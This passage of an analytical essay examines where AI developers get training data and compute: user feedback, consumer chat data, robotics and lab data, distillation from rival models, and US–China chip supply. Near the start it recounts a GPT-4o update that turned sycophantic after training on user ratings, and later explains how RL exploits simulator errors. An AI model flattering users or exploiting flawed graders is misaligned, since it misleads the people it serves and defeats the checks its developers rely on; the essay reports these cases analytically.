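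The tests before launch missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive numbers. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

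OpenAI does not attribute the problem to user ratings alone, and it still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the episode undermines the idea that having more users improves training. When a developer averages ratings from *n* users, random noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but if people systematically prefer flattery, the resulting bias stays the same however large *n* becomes. A hundred million more users would only have let OpenAI measure that preference more precisely.

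### Permission to train on conversations

Companies do not always have the right to train on what their users do. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six leading American developers for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and found that all six appeared to train on chats by default. Some kept the data indefinitely, and four appeared to train on children's chats.

Anthropic changed its terms in 2025 to get more of this data. Under *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), people on its free and individual paid plans could let the company train on new or resumed chats, including sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code. Existing users had to accept or decline by 8 October to keep using Claude. If users agreed, Anthropic would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. It said the data would help future models with coding, analysis and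 reasoning, which suggests it wanted to improve more than the models' tone.

GitHub followed on 24 April 2026. Unless users opt out, it now trains on what individual users type into its Copilot coding assistant and the suggestions they accept, along with the surrounding code and file names. GitHub promises in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) not to train on private code in storage, but it can use snippets that pass through Copilot while someone works on that code.

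Both companies exclude their business customers. Anthropic's change does not cover its services for companies, governments and schools, or access through its programming interface. The excluded sessions must contain much of the professional work that developers otherwise pay experts to recreate, and everyday consumer requests cannot replace it, however many there are.

AI developers can also collect user behaviour data from their own employees. Before the change, GitHub had trained on the sessions of Microsoft employees, and it reports that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. Any large technology company employs thousands of programmers and can ask them to use its tools.

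### Large audiences and strong models

China offers a rough natural comparison, because a few companies reach nearly everyone online and others have little besides a chatbot. The market research firm QuestMobile measures both total reach and chatbot use. The figures for total reach below come from *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026), and most of the chatbot figures come from *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The figure for Tencent's chatbot comes from *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), which uses another firm's data and puts ByteDance's Doubao at 528 million users when web users are included.

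| Company | People reached by all its apps, June 2026 | Monthly users of its chatbot, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 1.281 billion | Yuanbao, under 100 million |
| Alibaba | 1.265 billion | Qwen, 167 million |
| ByteDance (Douyin Group) | 1.259 billion | Doubao, 382 million |
| DeepSeek | its chatbot only | 130 million |

Audience size does not determine which companies reach the frontier. Tencent and ByteDance have larger audiences than Moonshot, whose Kimi app is not among the three largest, but they are not far ahead of it. 杜 and 罗 report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on some tests, including code for web pages. Moonshot then cut back part of its consumer service to save computing power for paying customers, so more users would have worsened its shortage at that point.

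Cursor's choice of a base model supports the same conclusion. Alibaba, Tencent and Meta had also released open-weight models, but Cursor picked Moonshot's after tests of coding knowledge and speed.

Meta and ByteDance know what their user records contain, yet both spend heavily on other data. Meta's apps reach more than three billion people a day, but in June 2025 it took a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, as *Feeding the machine* recounts. Scale sells data that paid workers produce. ByteDance now also buys more training data from outside.

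This comparison can rule out the strong claim, since a vast audience is evidently not enough to produce the best model and developers can reach the frontier with a smaller one. It cannot show that user data is worthless, because it covers only a handful of companies, which differ in chips, staff and strategy at least as much as in users. DeepSeek's audience is also large in absolute terms. QuestMobile found that DeepSeek users opened the app 65.9 times each in September, compared with 72.0 times for Doubao. Combined with the mid-year user numbers, that makes roughly 8.6 billion uses a month for DeepSeek and 27.5 billion for Doubao, a threefold lead that is modest when returns diminish this quickly.

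The benefit of more user data shrinks quickly. If users accept a quarter of suggestions, a million suggestions are enough to measure that rate with a sampling error of about 0.04 percentage points. A hundred million would reduce the error to 0.004, an improvement too small to affect any product decision. Training needs more data than measuring does, and Jackson and colleagues warn that live RL is noisy and requires large batches. But a coding tool with a hundredth of Tab's traffic would still handle four million requests a day. A large audience probably helps most with rare work, such as repairing software in an obscure language, where a small company might see only a few cases a month.

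The kind of user matters more than the number. Clicks from a billion people are useful to a video app, but data from a few hundred thousand programmers at work is more useful for training a model that writes software. Those programmers use tools from whichever company has the best model, so this data is at least as much a result of a model's capability as a cause of it.

### Work that only the physical world can grade

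Code is unusual because a model can practise in the same kind of environment where its programs will be used. A program that passes its tests on a sealed-off computer will normally pass them on a customer's computer too. Jackson and colleagues point out that a faithful simulation is much easier to build for coding, Cursor's field, than for robotics. In a robotics simulation, an engineer chooses the weight and friction of a cup, and these may differ from a real cup's.

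Small errors in a simulator matter more in RL than they would if the model tried actions at random, because RL searches for the actions that score highest and so tends to find the errors. Suppose a simulator judges 99 out of 100 grips on a cup correctly, and the good grips hold the cup 95% of the time. The remaining grip would slip in reality, but the simulator leaves out the moisture on the cup and gives it 100%. Training will settle on that grip. This is the same failure as the typed-in spreadsheet totals, but an accountant can find those by reading the answer, while finding this error requires someone to try the grip on a real wet cup.

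OpenAI showed both the promise and the limits of simulation in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Its researchers kept changing the simulator's friction, sizes and other properties during training so that the model could not rely on any one set of simulator errors. The real hand then solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the most difficult ones. Training took about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A hundred real hands running nonstop would have needed about 130 years, so robotics companies cannot simply replace simulation with real-world training.

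### Robots and factories

Many robot makers therefore start with human demonstrations. In 2025 Reuters described a site in Shanghai where the Chinese company AgiBot had about 200 people operating around 100 robots for 17 hours a day. They guided the robots through tasks such as folding T-shirts and making sandwiches, and the recordings became examples for a model to imitate. Local governments in several Chinese cities support similar centres.

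At full capacity, the Shanghai site could record about 12,000 robot-hours a week. Generalist AI, an American startup, said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of real handling data and was adding 10,000 a week. The two kinds of recording may differ in quality, but a single American company can clearly collect data on a similar scale to China's showcase site. AgiBot has also published more than a million of its demonstrations. An international group of laboratories had pooled a collection of about the same size, Open X-Embodiment, two years before.

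The argument that China has an advantage here resembles the old one about photo taggers and has the same weakness, because other countries can also hire and train robot operators. China's lead in hardware may last longer, since demonstrations recorded on one robot transfer imperfectly to a robot built differently, and whoever deploys the most robots can record the most demonstrations.

Factory data is a better candidate for a national advantage. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, 54% of the world total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. Most of these robots repeat a programmed movement, so counting them reveals little about how much useful data a country has. The valuable records are of failures, such as which furnace settings produced brittle steel. A foreign developer cannot recreate these records without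 a similar factory and has no obvious place to buy them. But each manufacturer keeps its records private, often even from domestic competitors. China has a national advantage in this data only if somebody persuades thousands of companies to share it.

### Automated laboratories

In biology and chemistry, experimental results are used to grade a model's proposals. In an automated laboratory, the model proposes experiments, machines carry them out, and the model uses the results to choose the next batch. In February 2026 OpenAI and the American company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed more than 36,000 reactions in this way and cut by 40% the cost of making a protein without living cells.

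Although 36,000 experiments is a huge number for a laboratory, it is tiny for RL. At 64 attempts per task, it would cover about 560 tasks, while developers train on tens of thousands of coding tasks. Experiments with living cells can take days, and more chips do not speed up cell division.

Measurements can also mislead if an automated grader misreads them. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 predicted materials, and in 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in Nature that it had made 41 of them in 17 days. The next year Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that software had misread the measurements and that many of the products were probably known compounds.

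Few of these results stay exclusive to one country for long. Scientists publish many of them, companies rent out laboratory time, and a rival can repeat most experiments with similar equipment. The lasting advantage is skilled staff and many machines. Unpublished results, particularly from failed experiments at drug companies, are harder to obtain, but these too belong to companies rather than countries.

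### Battlefields

Combat data comes closest to the old idea of a national data resource. It comes only from real wars, since exercises lack an enemy trying to jam the radio. By December 2024, according to Reuters, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of drone video from more than 15,000 crews. Such footage shows vehicles under camouflage, in smoke and through damaged cameras. It often also shows whether an attack succeeded, which gives developers a real outcome to train on.

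Ukraine bargains with access to its combat data. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train AI models on it. That month Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, and the American company Palantir opened a secure environment where developers can train and test models for detecting and intercepting enemy drones. Partners can improve their models this way while Ukraine keeps the recordings. Few owners of other data have that much control, because data is easy to copy once it has been shared.

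Ukraine's combat data therefore comfortably passes three of the tests for a national asset. It is concentrated in very few hands, it is hard to replace, and a government can withhold it. It may well also be the binding constraint for a drone that must recognise a tank. But its value fades because both armies keep changing their drones, jamming and camouflage, and Russia has been recording the same war from the other side. Neither two million hours of drone video nor footage from China's street cameras would do much for a model that repairs software.

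## Learning from the outputs of stronger models

Ukraine can let its partners train on drone footage without giving them the recordings. A company that sells access to a language model has less control, because its customers keep every answer they pay for and can train on it. A developer that is behind can use those answers in place of some of the experts, experiments and compute that the leader needed.

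### How distillation works

Distillation usually takes four steps:

1. The developer gathers prompts, such as maths problems or faulty programs.
2. A stronger model, called the teacher, answers them, ideally writing out its reasoning.
3. The developer filters the answers. Code has to pass tests, for example, and a maths answer has to match a known result.
4. The developer trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining text token by token.

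The word once had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used it for training a student to match all the probabilities that a teacher gives to possible next tokens. If the teacher gives "aspirin" 60%, "ibuprofen" 30% and "paracetamol" 10%, the student learns all three numbers. Its error on that token is

−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*),

summed over every possible token *x*, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. A student that trains on text sees only the token the teacher happened to write, so its error is −log *q*(*x*) for that one token. Over many samples the second quantity averages out to the first, so text alone works but takes more examples. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal enough for the original version, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

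The answers that stronger models write for training datasets have become much longer. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, the Alpaca dataset of 2023 had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. That is over 8,000 tokens per prompt, because the answers now include reasoning.

A developer can also train on data from its own models. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and in self-play a model writes and solves its own puzzles. This takes compute but does not depend on a rival's models.

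When a stronger model serves as a grader instead, the student learns from its own attempts and never sees the grader's solution. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum point out in *Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) that a strong grader matters most when work is hard to check. Any model can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but few can tell whether a student has correctly converted a whole program into another programming language.

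### What a follower saves

Learning from a stronger model's outputs most obviously saves expert labour. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) describes American developers as distilling from people, through vendors such as Mercor, while Chinese developers distil from American models and from each other. Zyphra, the AI company where Beren works, also prefers distilling from models because they are vastly cheaper than people.

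A solution from a stronger model costs less than an expert-built task. Anthropic's Fable costs $50 per million output tokens (Fortune, 2026), so a worked solution of 25,000 tokens costs $1.25. If only one in a hundred is good enough to keep, each usable solution costs $125, compared with $200 to $2,000 for an expert-built task. The expert's price also covers a brief and a grader, which a developer that distils must still get separately.

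Distillation also saves rollouts on tasks that the student almost never solves. If imitating a teacher raises the pass rate from 0.02% to 2%, the number of rollouts needed for each group with a success falls from about 5,000 to 88. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, that reduces the total from 500 million tokens to 9 million. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead.

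A student model's developers can also skip some failed experiments. A teacher's solutions show which habits work, such as running the tests before changing any code, and the student can copy them without repeating the search that found them. This saving has limits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

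Remler and Hayum add that harvested outputs spare Chinese developers' own limited compute, because the teacher runs on American chips. Lambert agrees that buying answers is one of the few ways for a company with more money than chips to get more compute. But generating the text takes fairly little compute. At the speed the rewriting project reached with a 70-billion-parameter model, 1,000 chips could produce 400 billion tokens in about two weeks. A frontier teacher would need more compute, perhaps several times as much. The follower saves more by not having to train a teacher of its own before it can generate text of the same quality.

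Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed to reach broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so on these figures distillation would narrow the gap but not close it.

Part of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 model into smaller Qwen models using about 800,000 examples. MATH and AIME consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

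| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student model kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only about 70% on the other two benchmarks. Judging by MATH alone would greatly overestimate how well distillation works. For this reason, Epoch AI also considers broader cases, such as OpenAI's mini models, and calls the evidence patchy.

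### Where imitation stops working

Imitation alone rarely takes a student model past its teacher, and the teacher's developer can move further ahead while the student trains. Developers can also keep their best models from the public. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer for general use. However, a student can overtake its teacher if it also receives other training. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company.

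Another obstacle is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide or summarise their models' reasoning. Lambert thinks it would be very hard to train on the models' outputs without that reasoning. A model trained only on final answers learns little about how to reach them. Anthropic says that several Chinese labs obtained reasoning text anyway, so hiding it has been only partly effective.

Examples from a teacher model also cover unusual situations poorly. If a student model copies each step of a 100-step task correctly 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. After a mistake, it faces a situation the teacher never demonstrated, because the teacher didn't make that mistake.

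A stronger model's outputs sometimes leave out a whole subject. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and a dataset of Claude's answers would therefore contain few answers to them. The gap would also fit with Moonshot having put little effort into hacking. Remler and Hayum warn more generally that distillation and a company's own priorities can produce the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

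The remaining limit, probably the most important for frontier models, is that RL requires the student's own rollouts. These take most of RL's compute, and Lambert points out that another model's outputs cannot replace them. The student's developer therefore still needs chips, environments and reliable graders. Beren thinks these are harder to get right than the first few successes, which distillation provides.

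### The disclosures and the denials

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

Anthropic published figures eleven days later. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company attributed 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all in breach of its terms. An exchange is a prompt and its answer. In June it told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reports. Its September report named seven Chinese labs and gave much larger numbers for some of them:

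| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The report gives no count for the other two, SenseTime and MiniMax. DeepSeek's figures changed the most. In February Lambert reasonably dismissed its 150,000 exchanges as negligible. Even if every exchange had been used to grade a rollout, they would have covered only about 2,300 tasks at 64 rollouts each. By July DeepSeek was averaging several times 150,000 exchanges a day.

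These counts do not directly measure training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' work, and used at least some of these exchanges for training. Alibaba had Claude help build RL environments, which is closer to engineering work than to distillation.

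Lambert put the February total at 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Remler and Hayum write that even a third of this would exceed the 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude", but a third is 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. The three companies also did not have equal shares. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 billion and 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset.

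The strongest official claim came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) described distillation as the core of Chinese companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. Some details are hard to believe. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 (August) and Sonnet 4.5 (September). The list may include models used to train later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the original R1 cannot have been trained on outputs from either of these two. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

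It is also unclear whether Moonshot distilled Fable to train Kimi K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The three agencies later repeated this claim. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to be used in training K3. Anthropic breaks down Moonshot's relayed traffic for only one period, when the vast majority went to Opus. The only attempt to distill Fable described in Anthropic's September report was Zhipu's. The government may have unpublished evidence.

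The accused companies have said little. The three labs that Anthropic named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba had not answered a Chinese newspaper's request for comment in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also named, in September. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

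After the accusation over K3, China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to CSET's translation of the ministry's statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. DW reports that the ministry accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models and accused Washington of double standards.

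Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. Still, a blanket denial is hard to believe. Remler and Hayum cite Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread.

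### How much distillation explains

Lambert and Beren accept that Chinese developers distil, but doubt that it explains much of their progress. Beren expects that losing access to American models would not hamper them greatly. The newsletter Interconnected predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Remler and Hayum add that technically skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to this much trouble for no benefit. Their point shows that the American models' answers are worth obtaining, but because answers are cheap, companies might obtain them even if they could manage without them.

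DeepSeek and Moonshot have done work that they could not have copied from the answers of a chatbot such as Claude. DeepSeek developed GRPO, which other companies have adopted. It also designed multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record a model keeps of the text so far, so long rollouts need less memory. In 2025, Moonshot published MuonClip, an algorithm for keeping very large pretraining runs stable. Cursor probably would not have chosen Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its starting model if Moonshot were good only at imitation.

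R1-Zero is a more direct test of whether a model needs a teacher, because DeepSeek trained it from a pretrained model using only RL, without first showing it worked solutions. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, compared with 79.8% for R1, which had additional training stages. Beren takes this as proof that a teacher is helpful but unnecessary. It is good evidence for maths, although the pretraining data came from a web that already contained plenty of ChatGPT's writing. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve R1. RL without a teacher is also harder to start on long office and coding tasks, because a weak model may never finish one.

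This record is strong evidence against the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that distillation saves a lot of time, because a company can invent its own architecture and still take its coding examples from Claude. Published methods describe the training algorithm in detail but often include little about where the examples came from. Somebody would have to train the same model twice, with and without the harvested data, to settle the question, and Remler and Hayum estimate that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

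Until then, Epoch AI's several-fold saving is a reasonable middle estimate of what distillation can achieve in the best case. Its effect on frontier models is probably shrinking. Lambert argues that distillation mattered more before developers scaled up RL, when fine-tuning accounted for more of a model's final performance.

### Access as a national asset

American companies have most of the strongest teacher models, and a good teacher model can relieve a real shortage when a developer enters a new field. But the companies sell access to the public, and they cannot easily tell a customer who wants an answer from one who wants training data. A government could reliably keep the answers from a rival only by stopping general sales, and its own companies would lose that business. Distilled skills also spread. Once one Chinese developer has trained on a model's answers and released its own model,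 the others can learn from that one, as Remler and Hayum note.

Open-weight models weaken the case further. Suppose a developer wants a million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each. At the output prices Fortune reports, and leaving out the cost of prompts and failed attempts, they would cost:

| Teacher | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | $50 | $500,000 |
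| Kimi K3 | $15 | $150,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $44,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $8,700 |

The cheaper teachers are weaker, but that may matter less than it seems. Lambert reports that open research projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. A developer that downloads an open-weight teacher can also see its reasoning and all its output probabilities, which makes the original form of distillation possible. American developers use open-weight teachers too. Thinking Machines, for example, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, released in July 2026. The White House defends legitimate distillation. In the week it accused Moonshot, Kratsios said that such distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

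Access to a publicly sold model is therefore a weak national asset. It matters most in fields where the best American model is far ahead of every open-weight model, and only until one catches up. An unreleased model is a stronger asset because its developer can train its next models on outputs that rivals cannot buy.

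## Computing power and who has it

A developer can use unreleased teacher models, synthetic text and automatically built tasks in place of data it cannot buy, but producing any of them requires chips. Developers also use those chips to run experiments and serve customers, so a developer that is short of chips has to choose between these uses.

### What developers spend compute on

A developer's chips do five main jobs:

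- final training runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of the models it releases
- experiments, which are mostly small runs that test a method, but include some large models that the developer never releases
- generating and filtering synthetic data
- RL rollouts, which analysts count as part of a final run or an experiment, depending on the model
- serving customers

No frontier company publishes the full split. The best recent picture is of OpenAI, which used about half its compute in 2025 for research and development (R&D), including training, and half for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, break down the R&D half for three companies, using earlier data for OpenAI:

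| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If OpenAI's share stayed the same in 2025, final runs took only about 5% of all its compute.

The R&D totals for the two Chinese companies come from their stock exchange filings. To price the final runs, Denain and Wu estimated how many operations each released model took, then assumed a level of chip efficiency and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, its share falls to about 12%. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computation because chips sit idle more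 often during experiments.

The published cost of a single run is therefore a poor guide to what a model costs to develop. The best-known example is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported in December 2024 for training V3. DeepSeek noted in its paper that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek's spending followed Zhipu's pattern, the R&D behind a $5.6 million run would have cost about $46 million, excluding compute for serving users.

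Followers that skip some of the leader's failed experiments should be able to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Zhipu does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

Spending has since grown sharply. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, its compute cost $5.6 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Even an American company with plenty of money has trouble getting enough chips. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and has agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX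 through 2029.

### How much the United States and China have

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. This measure leaves out memory and software, which matter a great deal for some jobs.

By this measure, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how many of these the five largest American developers were using, based on their electricity disclosures, their financial filings and its own study of large data centres. The estimates were about 1.7 million for OpenAI (with a 90% range of 1.3 million to 2.2 million), 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI.

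The fullest count for China is in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented outside China | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
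| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate of legal purchases is the most certain because the sellers are public companies. Huawei accounts for over three quarters of the domestic total. The number of rented chips is mostly guesswork. ChinaTalk started from known data centres, such as a large one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for unreported capacity.

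ChinaTalk also separately estimated the total from the compute Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models, and got nearly the same result. That is reassuring, though two estimates this rough could agree by chance. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China.

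Smuggling may be larger than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blends two estimates. One takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents covered by indictments and press investigations and scales that number up, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each one sells. Such estimates change a lot with each new case. When US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

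Trade statistics support the same conclusion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Published figures for China's share of the world's compute range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its newest estimate, from October 2026, is based on where chips end up. Since 2022, about 10% have gone to China, including those made there, and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which brings its total to 14% of the world's 20 million chips.

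By any of these counts, the United States has several times as much computing power as China. China's total, including what it rents, is about 1.6 times what OpenAI alone was using, and dozens of Chinese developers and their customers share it. The gap is also growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world had at the start of the year.

### Why China cannot simply make more

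Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so Epoch AI puts its output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's.

China's chips are weaker partly because American-led export controls keep out the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon with light. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to use older machines and build up fine patterns in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to develop its own advanced machines until after 2030.

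More passes also mean more defects. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's on a similar process. The share of working chips is called the yield. If defects fall at random on the silicon, with an average of *D* per square millimetre, the yield for a piece of area *A* is

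yield = e^(−*DA*).

If 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work, the same defect rate would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips working. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each. For its 2026 model, the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank each piece to about 400 square millimetres. At that defect rate, the change would raise the share of pieces that work from 18% to 35%, but a smaller piece has room for less circuitry.

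For now, a shortage of memory limits Huawei's production even more than these problems do. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's production this year shows how much it depends on other sources:

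| Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would grow but stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei would have and gets 2.7 times as much computation from each gigabyte, so its output is almost 200 times as large. By 2028, Chinese factories should have cut the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's newer chips will then get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte as Huawei's, which leaves Nvidia's output about 100 times as large. The bottleneck therefore moves from memory to the processors, where SMIC's equipment is the main obstacle.

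Some factories in these forecasts do not exist yet, and Chinese companies might expand faster. Epoch AI modeled an optimistic case in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Imports could add more computing power sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

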